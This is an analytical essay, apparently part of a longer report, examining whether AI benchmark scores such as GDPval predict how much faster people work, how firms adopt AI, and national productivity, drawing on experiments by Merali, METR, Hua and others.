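How a benchmark is graded can affect its rankings more than its subject matter does. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and examined which pairs of benchmarks ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks labelled "reasoning" and benchmarks labelled "knowledge" were as similar to each other as benchmarks that shared a label. Whether two benchmarks both used an AI judge was a better predictor of similar rankings than whether they shared a label.

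The same method can find separate abilities where they exist. Desai and colleagues compared tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with tests of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones, and models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other. The study covered only benchmarks in which the model gives a single reply, so it left out the professional-task ones. Still, it suggests another explanation for the pattern Zhu found with three factors. The economic benchmarks may resemble each other because they run models in similar ways, with tools and many steps.

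GDPval rankings can change with the testing method. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its version of the benchmark. On Mercor's leaderboard, which uses nearly the same public tasks, Fable 5 is six points behind the older Claude Opus 4.8. The tasks can't explain this, so the difference must come from how Artificial Analysis and Mercor ran the models or graded the results.

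### Can questions about an occupation predict GDPval?

Questions from Wan and colleagues offer another way to check whether GDPval measures something specific to work. If it measured only general ability, questions about accounting should predict its accounting scores no better than any other test. Wan and colleagues used a language model to generate 50 questions for each of 43 GDPval occupations and gave them to ten models. An AI judge compared each answer with one from OpenAI's o3-mini.

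The models' rankings on an occupation's questions had an average correlation of 0.67 with their rankings on GDPval's tasks for the same occupation. The occupational questions predicted performance on GDPval at least as well as generic capability benchmarks did in most comparisons. Wan and colleagues report that only seven of the nine results were statistically significant.

Cheap questions about the right occupation seem to do slightly better than established general tests, which is some evidence that content matters. But with only ten models, a correlation of 0.67 for a single occupation is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over 43 occupations reduces the error due to the choice of questions, but not the error due to the choice of models, because the same ten appear every time. They were also mostly older or cheaper models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini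 2.5 Flash, because the researchers wanted to keep costs down. The result may not hold for the models firms would consider buying in late 2026.

Zhu's result and this one are compatible, because general ability can account for most of the differences in GDPval scores and still leave something for an occupational test to measure. Neither study shows how large that remainder is among recent models.

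### Choosing between models of the same month

Buyers usually choose among the latest models from three or four developers, and the high correlations are a poor guide to those. Buyers rarely have to choose between a model from 2023 and one from 2026.

Epoch AI warns that including models with a wide range of release dates raises correlations. Its data for one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two correctly. Comparing only a shortlist of recent models lowers correlations, as range restriction does in hiring studies.

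The size of the effect is easy to estimate. In Zhu's data, the plain average accounts for 77 percent of the variance in economic scores and leaves 23 percent. If the spread in general ability on the buyer's shortlist is a fraction *u* of the spread in the full data, and the prediction errors stay the same size, the average accounts for

0.77*u*² / (0.77*u*² + 0.23).

If the shortlist varies a third as much as the full set, this comes to about 27 percent. A general score that looked like a near-substitute for a work benchmark would then leave almost three quarters of the variation in the shortlist's work scores unexplained. Some of that variation would be real and some would be noise in the benchmark, and a single round of results can't separate the two.

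Some evidence suggests that the real part includes differences between developers. When Epoch AI removed general capability from its benchmark data, the largest remaining pattern was that models relatively strong at tasks requiring many steps of action, such as operating a computer, tended to be relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Claude models took the top five places on this scale, and OpenAI's models, including GPT-5, took the bottom five, so Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness". The pattern was only borderline significant, and the models are old. But many buyers ask whether to choose Claude or GPT, and a work benchmark could help them where a general score would not.

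The general factor may also be weaker among recent models. Across four common benchmarks, Krakauer found that one component accounted for 92 percent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to specialise in reasoning. Krakauer concedes that four models are too few to confirm this statistically.

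Artificial Analysis now publishes separate indexes for individual professions. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the finance and accounting index gives 30 percent of its weight to multi-step office work and 25 percent to business knowledge. A firm can relate such an index to its needs more easily than one general score. But most tests rank models similarly, so changing the weights will mostly reorder models that were already close.

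A sensible buyer would draw up the shortlist using a general score, which works well and cheaply for that purpose, and then compare the models on the work benchmark closest to the job. All of those results should come from one operator using the same set-up.

### Agreement between tests is not evidence about work

Many benchmark designers have not examined these questions. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4 percent of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, even counting fairly modest evidence such as the use of realistic tasks. When comparing models, 16.0 percent reported margins of error or statistical tests. About a third compared the benchmark with others on a similar subject, and 31.2 percent compared it with a more realistic setting.

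Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are better than most in this respect, but they came out too late to be included. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

But a benchmark could follow all the reviewers' recommendations and pass both of Zhu's tests without predicting anybody's productivity. Zhu predicted benchmark scores from other benchmark scores, and so did Wan and colleagues. If every developer trained its models on tasks that look like benchmark tasks, scores on all 12 benchmarks would rise together and predict each other very well, but an account manager with a messy client file might notice no improvement.

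A benchmark that adds no information beyond a general score may still predict productivity, if general ability is what makes a model useful at work. Zhu acknowledges that the study does not show whether the scores predict performance on professional tasks outside the leaderboard. None of these studies recorded what people get done with each model.

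## Do people work faster with models that score higher?

A firm that knows how often its staff would accept a model's work can estimate how many hours the model would save. It can use the formula from the GDPval paper:

*T* = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*.

Suppose a market report takes seven hours by hand (*H*), the model takes 0.1 hours (*M*) and the review takes 1.5 hours (*R*). If the worker accepts half of the model's reports (*w* = 0.5) and redoes the rest by hand, the expected time is 0.1 + 1.5 + 0.5 × 7, or 5.1 hours. If the worker accepts 80 percent, the expected time falls to 3.0 hours, a saving of 42 minutes for every ten percentage points of acceptance.

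The formula therefore predicts that people work faster with models that score higher, if the score is a good estimate of *w*. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 88 percent on Mercor's GDPval leaderboard and about 21 percent on the Remote Labor Index. The formula predicts that the market report takes 2.4 hours if *w* is the first score and 7.1 hours, slightly longer than without AI, if it is the second. Finding out which forecast is closer requires timing people at work.

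### What GDPval's speed estimates assume

When OpenAI released GDPval, it said the best models could do the tasks roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) repeated the figure, along with OpenAI's warning that it covers only the model's running time and fees. The appendix by Patwardhan and colleagues also counts the human work. The table shows how many times faster an expert would be with each model.

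| Model | Win rate | Nobody reviews | One try, then by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The models with higher win rates took longer to run, so their raw speed advantage is smaller, but the difference hardly matters once an expert spends 109 minutes on the review.

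In the last column, the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. This takes 1/*w* attempts on average, so the speed-up is

*w* × *H* / (*M* + *R*),

and a model with twice the win rate makes the expert twice as fast. The savings in money are slightly larger. GPT-5 makes the work 1.18 times cheaper with one try and 1.63 times cheaper with repeated tries, because an average task costs $361 in expert time and a review costs $86.

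In a 2026 update, Patwardhan and colleagues reported a win-or-tie rate of roughly 74 percent for the top model. If the other figures stayed the same, the speed-up would be about 1.85 times with one try and 2.6 times with repeated tries.

The estimate for repeated tries is too optimistic because it assumes that attempts are independent. Gemini 3 Flash had an average pass rate of 24.0 percent on APEX-Agents. If its attempts were independent, it would have passed 89 percent of the tasks at least once in eight tries. It actually passed 36.7 percent, so it tended to fail the same tasks repeatedly. Patwardhan and colleagues reply that a professional would correct the instructions between attempts, which should raise the success rate.

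The most important assumption is that the review catches every failure. Suppose the worker in the first example uses the model that produces acceptable reports 80 percent of the time, but misses a quarter of the bad ones. One report in 20 then goes out with a serious fault. The worker's average time falls from 3.0 to 2.65 hours because they redo fewer reports. If each fault later takes ten hours to find and repair, the average including repairs is 3.15 hours. In an experiment that measures time only until the worker submits the report, the careless review would look like a gain in productivity.

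The formula also leaves out the effort of telling the model what to do. GDPval's requests were already written, but at work somebody has to write them, and the effort varies widely. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) studied people planning trips with an AI agent. It measured the user's effort in each session by the amount of text they had to write and read, counting the agent's text at half weight. Among sessions with the same top quality rating, the one that took the most effort took about 70 times as much as the one that took the least. A benchmark that grades only the finished itinerary would score those sessions the same.

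### Merali's experiments with 13 models

The closest thing to a test of the forecast is a preregistered experiment in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025). Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their profession, either without AI or with one of 13 language models that Merali assigned at random. In one management task, participants had to correct the errors in a junior analyst's report on whether a textile company should expand into Greece, using two documents from the International Monetary Fund, and then email the analyst feedback. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 per task, and another $15 if experienced professionals graded their work at least 5 out of 7.

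Merali found that each year of model progress, measured by release date, was associated with about 8 percent less time per task. This is the most direct evidence that better models make people faster, but the calculation includes people who worked without AI and treats them as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The 8 percent therefore mixes the benefit of a newer model with the benefit of having any AI at all. Among the AI users alone, those whose model had ten times as much training compute (the number of calculations used to train it) took about 6 percent less time. A difference at least this large would turn up by chance about a third of the time even if compute had no effect (p = 0.31).

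The reported benefit of having any AI also depends on the measure. Merali found that base earnings per minute were 81 percent higher with AI after adjusting for profession and task, and 50 percent higher without the adjustment. But average time fell only from 26.7 to 25.0 minutes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both can be true because a few people who finish very quickly raise average earnings per minute a lot but barely change the average time. A manager planning staff hours would care more about the average time.

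Merali also compared "agentic" tasks, which require several steps with outside tools, such as making a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, with analysis and writing tasks. Time fell by 4.8 percent per year of model progress on agentic tasks, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and by 10.7 percent on the others. This difference nearly disappears when Merali accounts for participants' backgrounds, with rates of about 9.6 and 10.5 percent. There is better evidence that AI helped less overall on agentic tasks, where it raised base earnings by $0.18 per minute, compared with $0.83 on analysis and writing. Participants had a text-only chatbot with little access to tools, so the agents of late 2026 could do considerably better on agentic tasks.

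The results on quality are the most relevant to benchmarks. Merali had some of the models do the analysis and writing tasks on their own and had the same kind of graders score the results, which amounts to a small professional-task benchmark. The models' grades rose by about half a point for every tenfold increase in compute, and the best averaged over 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.5 working alone and about 4.3 working with AI, regardless of how good their model was. They improved the drafts of weak models but made those of strong models worse.

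So people did not produce better work with models that scored higher on their own. Merali concludes that people lower the quality of a strong model's work towards their own level. The payment rule may have contributed, because participants earned no more for a 7 than for a 5. But the average was 4.3, so many participants missed the bonus and might have earned more by submitting the model's answer unchanged.

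Merali had tested the method on translators a year earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024). In that study, 300 professionals translated short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. A tenfold increase in compute reduced the time they took by 12.3 percent, and this time their grades rose as well. The slower half, judged by a first task without AI, saved 21.1 percent per tenfold increase, while the faster half saved 4.9 percent. A better model may therefore be worth much more to a firm with many beginners than to a firm of experts.

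Both experiments compare people's results with each model's compute and release date, not with the models' scores on any published benchmark. Newer models tend to score higher, as Zhu's data showed, so the experiments offer some indirect evidence that people work faster with higher-scoring models. But they can't show whether GDPval predicts time saved better than a model's release date does.

### METR's trials with software developers

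In METR's early 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent (METR, 2026).

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, and 57 developers contributed more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18 percent for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, with a confidence interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4 percent, with an interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable.

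The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they left out jobs that would take 20 hours without AI but two with it. Withholding such tasks makes the measured benefit too small. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI saves 5 percent of the time on 60 of them and 50 percent on the other 40. The true saving is 23 percent, but if the developer withholds 20 of the tasks where AI saves 50 percent, the trial finds a saving of about 16 percent.

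There were other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long the task took. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates.

The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found some support for this. The speed-up was 6 percent across all tasks but 12 percent on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers were most likely to withhold tasks of this kind.

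Even the clean data from the first trial support more than one estimate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reanalysis, reproduces the 19 percent figure and shows that the same result can also be reported as a 24 percent increase in developers' total hours with AI. The first figure weights each task's proportional change equally, while the second adds up hours, so longer tasks count for more. Each task was done only once, either with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. The data are therefore consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 2.6 to 82.1 percent of the tasks.

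The change between the trials looks like progress, and chance would produce a shift that large only about 2 percent of the time if the estimates for the first group and for the returning developers were independent. But the trials can't show how much of the shift came from better models, let alone from higher scores. Both compared AI with no AI, and the tools, the developers' experience with them, the pay and the choice of tasks changed along with the models.

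### Felt speed and measured speed

People don't seem to know how much faster they work with each model, so asking them is probably not a reliable substitute for measuring it, though it would be much easier. Imai and colleagues note that the developers in METR's first trial believed AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower.

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of error on small everyday tasks, in studies with 2,691 people. Participants expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5. The easiest tasks took ten seconds longer with AI. People predicted their unaided times well, but took twice as long with AI as others had predicted, largely because writing the prompt took longer than reading the answer. Using AI didn't correct the mistake, as people who had just used it were more likely to choose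 it for the next easy task and to believe it was faster.

Professional tasks are hundreds of times longer, so a minute spent on a prompt matters much less. But METR's developers were experts doing hours-long work on their own projects, and they were wrong too.

From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in several ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Speed can increase more than value because people take on extra, less valuable work when AI makes it faster to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon instead of weeks, even though the project barely needed one.

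Epoch AI similarly argues that estimates of how long AI-assisted code would have taken without AI give an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

METR has several reasons to doubt the answers. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. Respondents also estimated that their work in March 2025 was worth 1.3 times what it would have been without AI. METR's first trial, which was running that month, found a slowdown, though with different people and a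 different measure.

Respondents reported larger gains for 2026 than for 2025, which is consistent with better models helping more. But people who have heard that a new model broke a record may feel faster for that reason alone. To find out whether scores predict speed, researchers have to measure speed directly.

### Comparing one model with another

In June 2026, the US government accidentally created such a comparison. The export controls that interrupted the Remote Labor Index's test of Claude Fable 5 took effect three days after the model's release and cut off all its users for 19 days. Most of the affected programmers moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0 for Fable 5. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of them on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and compared them with 8,908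 programmers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

Hua measured the share of proposed code changes that developers merged within seven days. Hua compared this share among Fable 5 users during the suspension with their share before and after it, then subtracted any change among the other developers over the same days to remove the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as a holiday. Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from −1.4 to +4.3. The Fable 5 users also didn't slow down without it. They proposed 4.8 changes a day before its release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

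Hua also compared the same developers' work in the week before and the week after they switched to a newer model, across five upgrades in 2026. The merge rate changed by −0.9 points (margin −1.9 to +0.2). Across six upgrades, developers who switched merged 2.4 percent more changes per week than those who didn't (margin −4.9 to +10.2).

This is the only one of these studies that starts from benchmark scores and measures real work, and its title fairly summarizes what it found. But it is much weaker evidence that higher-scoring models don't save time. Developers were already merging about 94 percent of their changes before upgrading, so the rate had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the developers who wrote them merged 95 percent themselves, mostly without anybody else's approval. METR's merge study, in which other people reviewed the code, found large differences in quality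 between models with similar test scores. Hua's measure would miss such differences, and it would also miss time saved by developers who finished the same changes faster.

The weekly count has no such ceiling, but it is too imprecise to detect a realistic gain. The upgrades were roughly two months apart. If time per task falls by 8 percent a year, as Merali estimated, it would fall by about 1.4 percent in two months, and people could do about 1.4 percent more work. That gain is well within Hua's margin of error, so the two results don't conflict.

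Hua suspects that developers mostly give AI tasks that the older model could already do, which would limit how much time a newer model could save. After an upgrade, their descriptions of code changes didn't get longer, and the share of new features didn't rise. Fable 5's former users named it in 82 percent of their changes before its suspension and 27 percent after it came back. They may have found Opus 4.8 good enough, or Fable 5 too expensive or too slow.

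Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, compared two models whose abilities were much further apart. In their data, 667 people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of the models. On their own, GPT-4o got 71 percent right, the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B got 39 percent, and people got 55.5 percent. GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, with overlapping margins of error. People gained only eight points more from GPT-4o, although it scored 32 points higher than Llama on its own.

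Llama helped even though it was worse than the average person, probably because people could ask it questions, argue with it and ignore it when it was wrong. Benchmarks don't measure this skill at working with AI, which Riedl and Weidmann find varies from person to person and overlaps only partly with skill at solving the problems alone.

The study tested old models on multiple-choice questions, which are very different from writing a market report, and it measured accuracy rather than speed. Still, together with Merali's results on quality, it suggests that differences between models shrink when a person does part of the work. If agents increasingly finish tasks on their own, those differences should affect the results more.

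### What a decisive experiment would need

A convincing experiment would randomly assign workers to models with known scores, using the same scaffold and ideally without telling them which model they had. Everyone would have AI, so the refusals that damaged METR's second trial should be less of a problem. Some people would still resent getting an older model, but probably fewer than refuse to work without AI.

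The participants would do their own work for several weeks, and the researchers would record all the time it took, including time spent writing prompts, reviewing output and fixing mistakes later. The people who receive the work would judge its quality without knowing which model had helped. A trial at the Chinese company Alibaba shows why researchers should measure quality as well as speed, and the whole job rather than only the part done with AI. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), an AI agent made customer service faster but worse on the chats it was allowed to handle, while the same workers became faster and better on the chats it wasn't allowed to handle.

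Such an experiment has to be large because tasks vary so much in length. Suppose most tasks take between about half and twice the usual time for their type (a standard deviation of 0.6 in the logarithm of time). Researchers would then need roughly 110 tasks per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent difference in speed between two models, and about 2,100 per model to have the same chance of detecting a 5 percent difference. Merali's analysis of AI users had 316 results for 13 models, or about 24 each, which is far too few to rank them.

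Detecting a correlation between scores and speed also requires enough models, however many people take part. To be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, the correlation has to exceed 0.81 with six models, but only 0.55 with 13. Testing 13 models on 2,100 tasks per model would take about 1,400 workers doing 20 tasks each. A large employer could run such a study by assigning models at random when it next renews its subscriptions.

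Researchers should also include models whose rankings differ between tests, such as one that is strong at office tasks and mediocre at exams. If every model that does well on GDPval also does well on science quizzes, the experiment can't show which test predicts speed. Researchers should also record how often workers accept each model's output, how long workers spend reviewing it and how long they take to redo the failures. Putting these values into the formula could then show whether an error in its forecast comes from the score or from the assumption that people review carefully and redo whatever fails.

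## Do scores predict adoption, jobs or productivity in the economy?

Nobody has run such an experiment yet, so the wider evidence comes from records of AI use and from national statistics. Patwardhan and colleagues built GDPval to show AI's economic relevance sooner than adoption and growth figures could. If GDPval does this, AI use should grow fastest in the kinds of work where scores rise fastest, and output should eventually rise too.

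### Benchmark gains and business use

The most direct test is OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2 December 2026), which covers business users of ChatGPT over the months in which OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6. From April to November, weekly requests to OpenAI's large reasoning models rose 3.5-fold per active user, while requests of all kinds rose only 1.4-fold, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Much of the growth in reasoning-model requests therefore came from people switching to stronger models rather than asking AI more often.

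OpenAI then compared 19 kinds of department, such as engineering, sales and research. The share of usage that went to the large models tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. The correlation was 0.34, so differences in GDPval gains account for about 12 percent of the variation in growth.

This correlation happens to be almost the same as the .33 that Sackett and colleagues give for work-sample tests in hiring, but it rests on only 19 data points. The true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.69. If scores and use were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would still turn up about 15 percent of the time.

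The design's one real strength is that it compares departments over the same months, so a shared upward trend in scores and use can't produce the correlation.

Usage can rise without output rising, though. If a sales team starts sending its price quotes to a large model instead of a small one, its usage share rises even if it writes no more quotes. OpenAI also measured proportional growth, so a department that went from 2 to 4 percent counts as growing faster than one that went from 30 to 45 percent.

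OpenAI was also studying its own customers with its own benchmark. Firms that tried ChatGPT and gave up, or chose Claude, aren't in the data. Demand could even be raising the scores, because a developer has a reason to train its models for the kinds of work where it sees demand growing. OpenAI concludes only that benchmarks may help to forecast usage, and that other things matter too.

Price also affects which models developers use. EconoTimes' *Estimate Finds a Weaker Link Between Model Intelligence and Developer Traffic* (2026) reports that a 10-point rise in a model's measured intelligence now goes with 20 percent more traffic from developers, down from nearly 69 percent in late 2025. One possible reason is that the older models were already good enough for most of what developers wanted. Selland's *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (2026) looks for signs of this on OpenRouter, a service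 that connects developers to about 400 models. About 80 percent of the volume went to models priced below $1 per million input tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads), and 3.3 percent went to models priced at $5 or more.

Volume understates how much buyers value the expensive models. If the cheap models cost an average of 30 cents per million tokens, developers spend at least two thirds as much on the most expensive 3.3 percent of the volume as on the cheapest 80 percent. OpenRouter's users may also care more about price than a bank with an annual contract. Still, a model can lead every benchmark and account for only a small share of usage.

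### What AI could speed up and what people use it for

Scores could also predict use poorly because people don't use AI for much of what it can already do. To measure this, Wan and colleagues had a language model take the role of a worker, split each task in the O*NET database into steps, and estimate how long each step takes with and without a chatbot. They ran this three times per task and took the median.

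Taking reservations, one of a restaurant host's tasks, shows why the steps matter. An older method, which compares each task with a list of AI capabilities, estimates the time saved at 80 to 100 percent. The step-by-step method estimates it at under 25 percent, because a chatbot that isn't connected to the restaurant's systems can't do much to update the waiting list or call customers back. By the step-by-step method, workers in 47 percent of occupations could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of their tasks, compared with 69 percent by the older one.

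Wan and colleagues then looked up how often people use Anthropic's Claude for each task. Of the 7,159 tasks on which AI could save at least a quarter of the time, 79 percent had little or no Claude use.

The same data also show a fairly strong link between estimated capability and use. People used Claude noticeably for 21 percent of the tasks that AI was estimated to be able to speed up, compared with only about 5 percent of the other tasks in O*NET. Some of this link may be circular, since the language model that made the estimates had probably been trained on a lot of text about what people use chatbots for.

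The 79 percent probably also overstates how much potential goes unused. Wan and colleagues counted a task as having little use if it made up less than 0.0025 percent of Claude's work-related traffic. In an occupation with 20,000 workers and 20 equally long tasks, each task takes up about 0.0006 percent of the total working time of some 160 million American workers. All 20 tasks would fall below the cut-off even if everyone used Claude equally for everything. The data also exclude people who use ChatGPT for the same work, and the time savings come from simulated workers rather than observation.

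*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) uses public data instead of a company's private records. Of 1.7 million English conversations with free versions of ChatGPT, 47 percent concerned work, and the researchers matched these to O*NET tasks. Only 0.4 percent of occupations showed AI use for at least three quarters of their tasks, compared with about 4 percent in an earlier study of Anthropic's data. A count of occupations with any AI use would therefore greatly overstate how much of their work involves AI.

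They also tested an AI agent, built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, on almost 5,000 simulated scenarios from nine occupations. The agent completed the workflow perfectly in a larger share of scenarios than the share built from tasks that people were bringing to ChatGPT. This agrees with the finding on Claude, but some of the gap is due to the passage of time, because many of the ChatGPT conversations are with models as old as GPT-3.5, while the agent is from 2026. Kimi K2.5 also wrote the scenarios and played both the user and the software tools. Even under these favorable conditions, the agent got only about 60 percent of the required tool calls right. An agent that follows the right steps but enters the wrong client number hasn't done the work, so the test may overstate how much work an employer could hand over to it.

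### From tasks to national productivity

Suppose that people did use AI wherever it helped. Economists have a simple rule for turning savings on individual tasks into a national figure, based on a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978:

productivity gain ≈ affected share of the economy × average cost saving.

The workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of US GDP. If, for example, they spend 60 percent of their time on tasks like the ones in the benchmark, that work accounts for about 6 percent of GDP. With one try per task, GPT-5's win rate of 39 percent gives a speed-up of 1.12, which reduces the time spent on those tasks by 11 percent. The later win-or-tie rate of 74 percent gives a speed-up of about 1.85, which reduces it by 46 percent.

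In late 2026, 16 percent of US employees surveyed by the polling company Gallup said they used AI daily (*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 2026). The last row of the table is based on the assumption that only this share of the workers uses the model.

| | Rate of 39% | Rate of 74% |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on each task | 11% | 46% |
| National gain if all of these workers use it | 0.6% | 2.8% |
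| National gain if 16% of them do | 0.1% | 0.4% |

These gains raise the level of productivity once, not every year. Even if GDPval perfectly predicted time saved, nearly doubling the score would add only about 0.3 percent to national productivity at that level of use. Office workers probably use AI more than other employees. At twice the rate, the gain would be about 0.7 percent, but that still assumes daily users use AI for every suitable task. In this calculation, getting more people to use the model matters at least as much as improving its score.

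### Why one forecast is about 30 times another

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu used this rule to forecast the effect of AI over ten years. Merali applied the same rule to results from the experiment on 13 models and got a total of about 20 percent, whereas Acemoglu's inputs give less than 1 percent.

| Input | Acemoglu | Merali |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could affect | 19.9% | 19.9% |
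| Share of those worth automating within ten years | 23% | 100% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% |
| Effect on each task | 27% | 175% |
| Total productivity gain | 0.7% | 19.9% |

Acemoglu's GDP forecast, 0.9 to 1.6 percent, is slightly higher than his productivity forecast because AI also attracts investment. Merali's larger effect per task multiplies the total by 6.5. Assuming that automation is always profitable, because AI costs very little compared with professional wages, multiplies it by another 4.3.

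Merali gets 175 percent by starting from the finding that base earnings per minute were 81 percent higher with AI. Merali assumes that better models cut the time per task by 8 percent a year, and uses the fifth year as the average for the decade. By then a task takes 66 percent of the time it takes with AI now, and 1.81 / 0.66 is about 2.75, a rise of 175 percent.

But the 175 percent figure is a rise in output per hour, and the rule requires a cost saving. Someone who gets 2.75 times as much done per hour needs 64 percent less time for the same work. Using 64 percent instead of 175 lowers the total from 20 percent to about 7 percent.

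The rule is an approximation for small changes, and with changes this large the gain depends on how people respond to cheaper work. If the economy keeps doing every task in the same proportions, the gain is about 8 percent. If people spend the same share of their money on the cheaper tasks, and so buy more, it is about 12 percent. It reaches 20 percent only if they shift much more of their spending to the cheaper tasks (an elasticity of substitution of 2). That could happen with software, since people seem to want far more of it when it gets cheap, but it is less likely with tax returns, because most people need only one a year.

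The 81 percent starting figure is also generous. The speed-up from AI was only about 7 percent when measured by average time per task. With 7 percent as the starting figure and Merali's 8 percent a year, the rule gives a total of about 4 percent. The 8 percent also includes some of the benefit of having AI at all, which the starting figure already counts.

Acemoglu's inputs look dated, which would make his forecast too low. The 27 percent comes from early studies of call centres and writing tasks, and the exposed share of 19.9 percent comes from a 2023 assessment of what language models could do. Models have since become much better and cheaper, so more tasks should now be worth automating. The true figure probably lies between the two forecasts, and Merali's own data seem to support a few percent over the decade better than 20 percent.

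Neither calculation includes AI speeding up research or creating new kinds of work, which explains much of the gap between their results and the most optimistic forecasts. Wan and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thinks AI could bring growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. Ten years at 10 percent would make the economy 2.6 times as large. Under the inputs Acemoglu and Merali share, productivity would rise by only about 13 percent even if AI did every affected task for free, assuming the economy kept doing tasks in the same proportions. Growth as fast as Amodei suggests would require AI to take over far more than a fifth of tasks or greatly speed up innovation. Benchmarks made of today's office tasks are poor evidence of whether either will happen.

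### What the statistics show

GDPval's top score rose from 47.6 percent in September 2025 to 88.3 percent on Mercor's late-2026 leaderboard, though the grading may differ. Business use has grown much more slowly. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. More than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do.

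Fewer firms report an effect on profit. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 percent. This doesn't fit the expectation that profits would follow scores, but the figure doesn't measure the size of the effect. A company that reported a small effect last year and a large one this year counts the same both times. Profit can also stay flat when productivity rises. If every medical equipment manufacturer writes quotes in half the time, competition may push them to cut prices, which passes the benefit to their customers.

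The evidence that AI affects jobs is stronger for young people than for workers in general. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount had not clearly fallen. But Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure, which suggests that something other than AI is at least partly responsible.

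The abilities that benchmarks test would most plausibly affect young workers first. A GDPval task, with its complete instructions, attached files and no client to deal with, resembles work a manager would give a new graduate. But these studies compare occupations by their exposure to AI, not by benchmark scores. Also, GPT-4o, released in 2024, would have made experts slower by GDPval's calculations. If much of the fall in hiring happened before 2025, better scores can't have caused it, although employers' expectations about AI might have.

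Even a perfect measure of productivity wouldn't be enough to predict what happens to jobs. If AI lets each account manager write 25 percent more quotes, a firm with ten of them could do the same work with eight, or keep all ten if faster quotes bring in enough new customers. The outcome depends on demand, which no benchmark measures.

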